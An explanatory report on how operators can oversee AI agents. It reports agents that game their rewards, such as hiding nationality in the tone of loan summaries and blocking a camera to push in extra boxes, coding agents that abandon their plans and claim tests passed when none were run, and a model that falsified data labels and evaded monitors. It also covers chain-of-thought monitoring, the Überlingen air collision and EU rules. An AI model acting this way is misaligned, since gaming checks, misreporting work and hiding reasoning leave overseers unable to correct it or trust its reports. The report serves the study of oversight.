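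In the second setting, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised her finances if she was Welsh and questioned them if she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, this model's performance fell sharply, but the performance of the MONA model did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

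The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the monitor caused it. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the ordinary model appeared to have learned to evade it. But in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

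The third setting was a grid on which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera was meant to limit the agent to one box by ending the game when it saw a box go in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which they completed it without cheating.

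Much of the reward that MONA gave up in these experiments came from cheating, but in other settings the lost reward could come from good plans. Farquhar and colleagues think that a MONA agent would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

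The overseer must base approval on a prediction of what a step will achieve, not on its results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the same could happen if the overseer consulted a prediction market, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward without telling anyone.

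MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating in a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. An agent could also mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. Letting the agent explain each step before the overseer judges it may help the overseer understand why a good step is useful, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it can also make this kind of cheating more likely.

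If people couldn't judge every step, a trained model would have to give the approval instead. Heath (2026) later tested this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, after first using data released with the original study to confirm its results for a neural network playing the box game. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with models that estimated whether a step would lead to the intended result or to cheating. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

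Heath attributes this mainly to too little training. That agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera first, so this agent's clean record is weak evidence that approval from a trained model is safe.

### The price of a better plan

Closeness to human behaviour can at best limit an agent's harm to a certain multiple of the harm its base policy would cause. The agent may also do far more work than the person it learned from. An agent that uses q = 0.01 and handles 100 times as many conflicts as one controller could cause up to 10,000 times as many accidents and still be within its bound. With a KL penalty, even a limit relative to the harm the person would cause depends on how accurately the predictor models what that person would never do.

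The rarer a better plan is, the more designers have to loosen the limits on an agent before it will choose that plan. If a controller would think of an excellent plan only once in 10,000 conflicts, a quantilizer needs a q of about 0.0001 to choose it reliably, which raises the limit on harm to 10,000 times the controller's. An agent with a KL penalty is penalised 9.2 nats for the same plan, and would be penalised exactly as much for a terrible plan that was equally rare. Both methods treat rarity as a sign of danger, so designers can't allow rare good plans without also allowing rare bad ones.

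Learning from examples can also leave an agent with fewer ways of solving a problem. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained small language models to find paths through networks in which some routes were easier than others. One model learned by matching a copy of itself that had seen an example of a correct answer. It did well on ordinary problems but relied on the easy routes, and it solved none of a harder set with some paths removed. A KL penalty in its training didn't prevent this. The examples were the model's own answers, so the result only suggests what might happen with human examples.

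Under MONA, overseers judge a plan by whether it makes sense to them, however rare it is, so a plan that no controller would have thought of can earn full approval. But MONA gives no numerical limit on harm, and its safety depends on how well overseers judge each step. Overseers who favour plans close to their own, as MAHALO's controllers tended to, would teach the agent their habits, including those that a better plan would have to break.

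## Can operators rely on the stated plans of language-model agents?

An air traffic controller can check an advisory against the red zones on the display, which don't depend on what the agent advises. Operators of language-model agents seldom have a similar independent check. The same model writes the plan, carries it out by running commands and using other software, and then writes the report the operator reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) that research on trust in automation has assumed that designers specify what the operator sees. Because a language-model agent writes its own explanation, the operator has to check the explanation as well as the work.

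### Three gaps between the account and the work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a payment page. The agent plans to read the settings file, change one function and run the tests. If it changes the function but never runs the tests, its actions don't match its stated plan. If its written reasoning justifies the change on technical grounds when the real cause was an old comment in the code that suggested it, the reasoning doesn't match the cause of the decision. And if its final message reads "Fixed, all tests pass", the report doesn't match what happened.

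The developer can find both the missing test run and the false claim about it in the log, which the surrounding software records automatically. But the log can't show why the agent chose that change. Finding out requires an experiment on the model, such as deleting the comment and seeing whether the agent still makes the same change. An agent can also follow its plan exactly and still give a false reason for it, so checking for one kind of mismatch doesn't rule out the others.

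### Do people notice a flawed plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 online participants who used an assistant running on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer, in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan before it ran, approve or correct each action as it came up, do both, or do neither. Three of the six initial plans had flaws.

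Of the participants, 63 could do neither and 60 could do both. The table shows how many of the 63 trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and compares their results with those of the 60.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Currency exchange** | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| **Credit card payment** | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
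| **TV repair booking** | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| **Alarms** | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| **Flights** | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| **Trip to Japan** | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, 86 per cent of these participants trusted a flawed plan and 87 per cent trusted a correct one. Letting people edit the plans didn't help them tell flawed plans from correct ones. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average was about 50 per cent in all four groups, the same as someone would have scored by trusting every plan.

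In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the assistant performs only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet only 10 to 13 per cent of the participants who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result. Editing also made the correct plans slightly worse on average, and the alarm task went wrong significantly more often when participants could change the plan.

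Supervising the actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct each action got the right result about 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly improved the results or changed how much people trusted the assistant, and both made the work more demanding.

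The Japan task also shows a flaw in how trust was measured. The researchers asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but scored the answer against the quality of the plan. By that standard, it was right to trust the Japan plan, which failed 94 per cent of the time without supervision, and wrong to trust the credit card plan, which worked 78 per cent of the time. Even with a top-rated plan, the assistant got about a third of the tasks wrong, usually because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Those mistakes happen after the plan is written, so reading it more carefully can't reveal them.

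### Plausible but wrong

He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked good. The plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote that there was no "space for improvement". Language models produce text like this whether or not the content is right, so neatness is poor evidence of quality. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, participants similarly accepted wrong answers more readily when the answers came with an explanation.

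The flaw in the currency plan was also hard to see in the text. "Buy the euros and sell the dollars" is a sensible instruction to a bank clerk, and is a mistake here only because of how this assistant turns steps into actions. He and colleagues therefore suggest showing the predicted action beside each step. They also suggest letting the agent simulate the whole task first, so that the user can judge the plan by its results.

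GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the agents of 2026, so the assistant's error rates are out of date, though the finding about people may still hold. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will probably be in plans that look just as good, and people who rarely see mistakes have less reason to look for them.

### Abandoned plans

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied what agents do with their plans in real work. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The logs contained 355,942 actions. A language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' messages and the claims from their final reports. The researchers then sorted plans, actions and claims into the same six types, such as reading files, editing files and running commands. For the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, they calculated:

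divergence = 1 − (planned steps found in the log, in the planned order / all planned steps)

If the agent planned a read, an edit and a test run, but the log contains only two reads and an edit, then two of the three planned steps match and the divergence is one third, which was also the median.

On average, agents did not carry out 27.7 per cent of their planned steps. This figure is rough. It could be too low because the six types are broad, so an agent that planned to run tests but only ran a text search would count as having run a command. It could also be too high, because 33 of the 171 extracted steps that the researchers checked by hand weren't in the agent's text, and steps that nobody planned are likely to look abandoned.

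An agent should sometimes depart from its plan, such as when it finds the cause of a problem in an unexpected file. Developers were no more likely to revise an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00). But an operator who approved the plan needs to know that it changed.

The study didn't count how often reports disclosed an abandoned step, but its data give a loose upper limit. Such an admission would normally take the form "I did not do X", and only 1,075 of the 20,641 extracted claims had that form. The collection has about 5,450 reports, so at most one in five can have contained such a claim. Some of those claims will have been reassurances, such as that the agent had not touched a file.

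### Reports that drift towards the plan

The average report referred to 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions. Low coverage is expected in a summary. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a report with one action per claim would cover about 7 per cent. Reports were nearly as complete in sessions that later needed correction as in the others, with a difference of 1.6 percentage points, so a developer can't use a thin report as a warning that something went wrong.

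To see whether reports followed the plan or the actions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated:

drift = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log

Suppose the agent in the earlier example reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan but only one matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Median drift across all sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the actions. But drift rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions where agents departed furthest from their plans, their reports resembled the plans more than the actions.

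Part of this relationship follows from how drift is calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so drift can't be positive. A departure from the plan makes positive drift possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the finding is still informative.

In one report, an agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. In another, an agent announced a new request to merge code when it had only looked at existing records. The researchers hand-checked 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found no support in the log for 63 of them. They had picked the sample to cover different verdicts, so 63 out of 99 isn't an estimate of how often reports are false.

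The same check gives reason to doubt that a second language model can review the reports reliably. The model Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used as a judge accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims. It came from the same family as most of the agents, which may have made it more lenient. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from its verdicts on whether claims were true. They recommend showing the plan, log and report together, and marking any claim about an outcome, such as passing tests, when the log contains no action that could have verified it.

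Newer models still have this fault, though perhaps less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of a model released that September, lists overclaiming success as an example of minor misbehaviour. It also reports a simulated research task, run by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person. Apollo doesn't treat the low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

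### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

Language models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, mainly because doing so improves their performance. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In a common test, they ask a model the same question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

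A model's stated reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models used a hint while writing that they saw none. Models trained to reason at length do better than other models on such tests, according to research cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), but they are far from reliable.

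Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three kinds of unfaithful reasoning, and each needs its own test:

| What goes wrong | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the space to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Shorten or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as expected |
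| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops |

The hint results may understate how useful written reasoning is. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it needs to write down very little, but it may be unable to solve a long problem without writing down intermediate steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which monitoring worked better when the added information shaped the intermediate reasoning than when it mainly affected the final answer.

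Operators often can't see the original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. A summary can leave out hesitations and reversals that would have prompted the operator to look more closely. Only 11.5 per cent of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning messages, and their median length was 40 characters.

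### How researchers score monitorability

An operator may not need an agent's reasoning to be faithful in every detail if it still reveals problems. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect an agent's behaviour from its written reasoning and actions. The observer, or monitor, is usually another language model, because agents produce far more text than people can read.

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, because a monitor can see an agent's reasoning and still accept a plausible but wrong argument. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models grade analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the three models that wrote the analyses,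 the jury matched the human grade 42 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Of 34 incorrect analyses by the three models, the jury marked only four as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted an explanation of how a program could overrun its memory, although the functions involved all stop reading at the same point, so the overrun couldn't happen that way.

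A monitor can also succeed without the reasoning. In a second test by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answers. To measure what the reasoning adds, researchers therefore have to compare monitors with and without access to it.

OpenAI does this by giving the monitor the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or both. The monitor then answers a question about the agent's behaviour. It might have to decide whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps the agent took to solve a problem, or whether the agent cheated on a coding task. OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean²:

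g-mean² = share of real cases detected × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that flags half of all work at random scores 0.25.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower with Astra at most reasoning lengths, and monitors that saw everything generally did too. Monitors that saw only the actions scored higher with Astra, partly because in some tests its final answers were more likely to mention a hint.

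The main reason for the decline is that Astra writes less. Its reasoning is often short and sometimes empty, so it leaves out evidence the monitor needs. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length. The exceptions were two sets of tests in which the added information changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that information. Astra can also do many more tasks with no written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors when instructed to, but found no sign that it could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text.

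OpenAI released Astra partly because its other tests suggested better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitoring system flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. A less monitorable model would probably get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. But to explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to have caught Astra's violations at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. That seems unlikely for violations such as deleting data, which are visible in the model's actions, so Astra probably did behave better, though it is uncertain by how much.

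Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman, whose survey runs to October 2026, quote Google DeepMind as saying that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models but still writes legible and informative reasoning. Anthropic reports that its scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in its more powerful models, but that every model still shows some.

The trend could continue for reasons unrelated to any one model. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more computation without writing it down. OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed this, and is quite confident that architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. According to TNW (2026), OpenAI's chief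 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from causing a "race into unmonitorability". Pachocki was one of about forty researchers who called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity in July 2025.

### Is imperfect reasoning better than none?

Some misbehaviour is hard to recognise without reading the agent's reasoning. If an agent does badly on a research task, its actions may not show whether it tried and failed or wasn't trying. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions, even with Astra. OpenAI also believes that monitoring the reasoning would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitor had been running, though nobody can test that claim now.

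The case against relying on stated plans is that people and monitors accept reasoning because it sounds right. Developers can also make reasoning look better without improving the behaviour behind it. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions. The operator would then see fewer warning signs, but the risk would be just as great.

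Both sides are right about different uses of the reasoning. Suppose 1 per cent of sessions contain a serious problem, and a monitor that reads the reasoning flags 60 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. A flag then raises the chance of a problem from 1 per cent to about 23 per cent. If a model with less informative reasoning cuts the monitor's detection rate to 30 per cent, a flagged session still has a 13 per cent chance of a problem and is well worth investigating. But a session without a flag now has a 0.7 per cent chance of a problem, hardly better than the original 1 per cent.

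Whether a monitor makes the operator safer depends on how much other checking the operator gives up because of it. Suppose a developer without a monitor would inspect half of all logs and find half of the problems, since an inspection always finds the problem. With a monitor, the developer inspects every flagged log but only one in ten of the others. If the monitor flags 60 per cent of problems, the developer finds 64 per cent in total. If it flags 30 per cent, the developer finds only 37 per cent and would have been better off inspecting half of the logs without a monitor.

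An operator therefore needs to know the detection rate before cutting back on other checks, and to know when it changes. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators, including how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor and how much reading an agent's reasoning adds to reading its actions. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported all five, but no single company has. Most of the published figures come from private tests that outsiders can't repeat, and the methods differ too much for an operator to compare one company's agents with another's.

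## How do safety-critical settings differ from open deployment?

The table compares air traffic control with open deployment, in which the public or firms use an agent for varied tasks, with no fixed operating conditions and no trained operator. The example of open deployment is coding agents. A controller or pilot who doubts an advisory may have only seconds to respond, whereas a developer who doubts an agent's report can stop and read the log. However, the system that issues the advisory has one narrow job, and the person receiving it has trained for the situation.

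| | Air traffic control | Open deployment of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's training** | A licence, ratings for particular airspace and practice in simulators | None required; some users can't read the code the agent writes |
| **Limits on the task** | A mapped sector, known types of aircraft and a short list of instructions | Whatever the user asks for, with any software the agent can reach |
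| **Time to decide** | Minutes for an ordinary conflict, seconds for an imminent collision | Usually as long as the user likes, though agents work faster than people can read |
| **Reversibility** | A controller can turn an aircraft back, but nobody can undo a collision | Edits to files are easy to undo; payments, public posts and deletions without a backup are not |
| **Who sets the reference strategy** | Controllers, through rules, training and local habit | Often nobody, because the user specifies only the result |
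| **Testing before use** | Trials with operators and approval by a regulator for stated conditions | The developer tests a general model, but rarely the user's own set-up |
| **Incident reporting** | Independent investigators publish causes and recommendations | Developers largely choose what to investigate and publish |

Training is one reason why controllers have a strategy for an agent to match. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment in which students with three hours of instruction preferred to change altitude (72 per cent), followed by speed (19 per cent) and heading (9 per cent). Professionals, by contrast, rarely use speed changes. Other studies in the survey suggest that controllers become more consistent with experience. Many users of coding agents are more like the students, in that they know what result they want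 but have no settled way of getting it.

### The Überlingen collision

Air traffic control also shows what can happen when a person and a machine give opposite instructions and nobody has settled which to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on tracks that crossed at about a right angle. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

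Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will reach their closest point. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, explains how TCAS works. Above 20,000 feet, it warns of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest point. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

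The controller was alone on duty and, because an unexpected flight was landing at a nearby airport, had to move between two screens about ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone line, and the backup line was incorrectly programmed. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on his radar and called Zurich three times but couldn't get through.

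The table covers the last 50 seconds, with times from the official German investigation (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004) and the FAA's account.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| **21:34:42** | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| **21:34:49** | The controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet quickly | |
| **21:34:56** | The pilot starts to descend, and TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend", and the pilot complies about two seconds later |
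| **21:34:59** | The copilot points out the TCAS advisory, and the instructor in command replies that the controller "is guiding us down" | |
| **21:35:02** | The pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| **21:35:03** | The controller repeats the instruction, and the pilot then descends faster | |
| **21:35:10** | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| **21:35:13** | The controller places the other aircraft to the right, but it is on the left | |
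| **21:35:19** | | The crew reports a TCAS descent while the controller is busy with the other flight |
| **21:35:24** | TCAS advises a faster climb, and the copilot again says that it says "climb" | |
| **21:35:32** | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The controller hadn't known that TCAS was telling the Boeing to descend, and the Tupolev's crew didn't know it either.

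Both crews did what their training had taught them. The Tupolev's flight manual called carrying out the controller's instructions "the most important tool" and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on American guidance that told crews to follow TCAS advisories even if the controller said otherwise. According to the FAA, the manufacturer's guide was ambiguous. It described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller always had priority, but also told pilots to follow TCAS advisories against the controller's instructions.

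Something similar had happened in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then advised its crew to climb, but they kept descending, while a DC-10 also descended, as its own TCAS had advised. The 747's crew avoided a collision with a sudden dive that seriously injured nine people. The Japanese investigators recommended that crews always follow the advisory, but their recommendations reached the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

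### A priority rule

The Tupolev's crew could not have found the right answer just by judging which instruction was better, because the result also depended on what the Boeing's crew did:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They separate | They separate |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They separate |

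The controller had given his instruction too late to guarantee the required distance, but it would probably have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the aircraft collided. The two instructions were fatal only in combination, because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

Suppose that each crew follows TCAS with probability p, without knowing what the other will do. In this situation the chance of a collision course is:

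P(Tupolev follows controller and Boeing follows TCAS) = (1 − p) × p

If each crew is equally likely to follow TCAS or the controller, the chance is 25 per cent. If each follows TCAS 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 9 per cent. It falls to zero only when every crew follows the same source. That source could be the controller here, but then TCAS couldn't help when a controller had missed a conflict altogether.

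ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, effective that November. The current European version is in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. ACAS is the general name for systems such as TCAS. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Until the aircraft is back under a clearance, the controller is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

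The rule moves the decision from the crew to the people who write procedures and train crews. They can take their time comparing the controller's information with the system's, which a crew with 35 seconds left can't do, and choose once for everybody. At Überlingen, three seconds passed before the copilot mentioned the conflicting advisory, and the crew was still discussing it when the controller spoke again.

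There are good reasons to give the machine priority in this case. It issues an advisory only after the other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and it coordinates with the other aircraft. The controller at Überlingen couldn't do this because he didn't know about the advisories. Everyone involved also agrees that the aircraft should not collide, whereas controllers and designers can reasonably disagree about whether two aircraft should pass six miles apart or nine.

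TCAS achieves this with little conformance or transparency. It doesn't learn the pilot's habits, and its advisory is a few words and a range of vertical speeds on an instrument. Pilots can learn in training why a correct advisory may contradict a controller who sounds certain.

### Do pilots follow the rule?

Pilots often fail to follow advisories correctly. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, studied 1,184 advisories in core European airspace. After eight seconds, pilots were correctly following only 38 per cent of them. They had not responded to nearly 24 per cent, and were going the opposite way in 33 per cent.

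Disobedience probably isn't the whole explanation. "Level off" instructions made up 64 per cent of the advisories, and "climb" or "descend" instructions 23 per cent. Opposite responses reached 22 per cent for "climb" and "descend", so they must have been more common for the other advisories, at about 36 per cent or higher. Designers had introduced "level off" to replace an instruction to adjust vertical speed, because some pilots had adjusted it in the wrong direction. About half of the pilots told to climb or descend did not reach the required rate, which suggests hesitation or gentle handling as well as disagreement.

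Eurocontrol says its data can't directly show whether these responses made flying less safe, and most of the advisories did not concern aircraft about to collide. But the figures show that a clear rule is not enough to make people act on it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls timely crew response the most important single factor in the system's performance. It warns that some manuals could lead crews to think they may disregard an advisory when they can see the other aircraft. Pilots' representatives add that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

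Designers have responded by making the right action easier. Airbus offers one function that reduces unnecessary advisories in busy airspace and another that helps crews fly an advisory correctly. After Überlingen, the designers of TCAS also changed its logic so that it can reverse an advisory in more situations, such as when both aircraft are descending. The system therefore depends a little less on both crews obeying it.

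### More time in the power-grid control room

Electricity grids allow a different arrangement because their operators often have longer to act. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, ran a competition for agents that keep a simulated network working. An agent could change how much each power station produced, or change the network's connections in more than 70,000 ways. If it left a line overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, the line disconnected automatically, which could set off a chain of failures.

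Marot and colleagues expected people to remain in charge for the foreseeable future, so they asked the agents to warn an operator when unsure of their actions. They judged that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, because a later one left too little time and an earlier one was too vague.

They also treated the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm cost one unit, the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, and it could never exceed three. An agent could therefore raise three alarms in a row, but only about one and a half a day in the long run. The scoring discouraged silence too:

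- Avoiding a blackout earned 100 points.
- Failing without a relevant alarm lost 200.
- Failing after a relevant alarm earned 100 × (1 − minutes away from the ideal 35 / 25), with about a third taken off if the agent named the wrong area.

An agent that warned of trouble 20 minutes before a blackout would earn 40 points if it named the right area and 27 if it named the wrong one. These alarm points made up 30 per cent of the final score, and the cost of running the network made up the rest.

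This approach gives the operator a reason to look at a particular part of the network while there is still time to act. It works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to fail, because an agent that is confidently wrong will raise no alarm. The competition also used a formula in place of a real operator, so the results can't show whether real operators would respond well to the alarms or trust an agent more for sending them.

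### European rules on oversight and explanation

European regulators are now writing requirements for AI systems in both settings. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. The oversight measures should fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it.

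These duties don't apply yet. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, June 2026) reported that the EU Council had approved changes to the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the electricity supply, and the second applies to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

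The Act applies to aviation mainly through the sector's own rules. EASA has proposed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14, and hopes they can eventually support AI across aviation, beyond the areas the Act names. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers two levels of AI, one that assists people and one that teams with them.

The proposal is not yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the consultation had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA extended its concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, to advanced automation that might operate without a person present.

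Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that EASA's approach would make requirements depend on how much authority a system has and how badly a failure could affect safety. In a 2026 paper for ICAO, EASA says that people should have a clear and workable role, with training, responsibility, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. Placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough. The Zurich controller was in the loop, but he had two screens to watch and no working telephone.

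EASA also says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. Its earlier guidance, as Cocchioni and colleagues describe it, distinguishes explanations for developers, who need to know how an algorithm works, from those for front-line users. An engineer investigating a strange advisory may need the training data. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that a controller under time pressure may need only the aircraft separation the advisory aims for. They recommend fuller transparency for tasks such as planning, where there is time to use it.

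A fixed priority rule can be compatible with Article 14, even though the Article protects the operator's ability to disregard a system and the rule requires pilots to obey one. Pilots still have the controls and may depart from an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, so they can override the system, but procedure limits when they should. Designers of future systems that learn from data would have to show that such a limit is justified, because those systems would lack TCAS's decades of operational experience and might not have its narrow task.

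A general coding agent isn't among the Act's listed high-risk uses, so Article 14 usually won't apply to it. Users and companies have to decide for themselves how much oversight it needs.

### How closely do people watch coding agents?

Anthropic published usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent.

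Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action can stop a bad one without interrupting. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would produce more interruptions even if they watched no more carefully.

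Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. On the most complex tasks, the agent paused to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so its questions were an important part of oversight.

Anthropic also looked at actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A language model made these estimates, and a person counted as "involved" may not have understood or even read what the agent was doing. All the figures predate the models released later in 2026, and they don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

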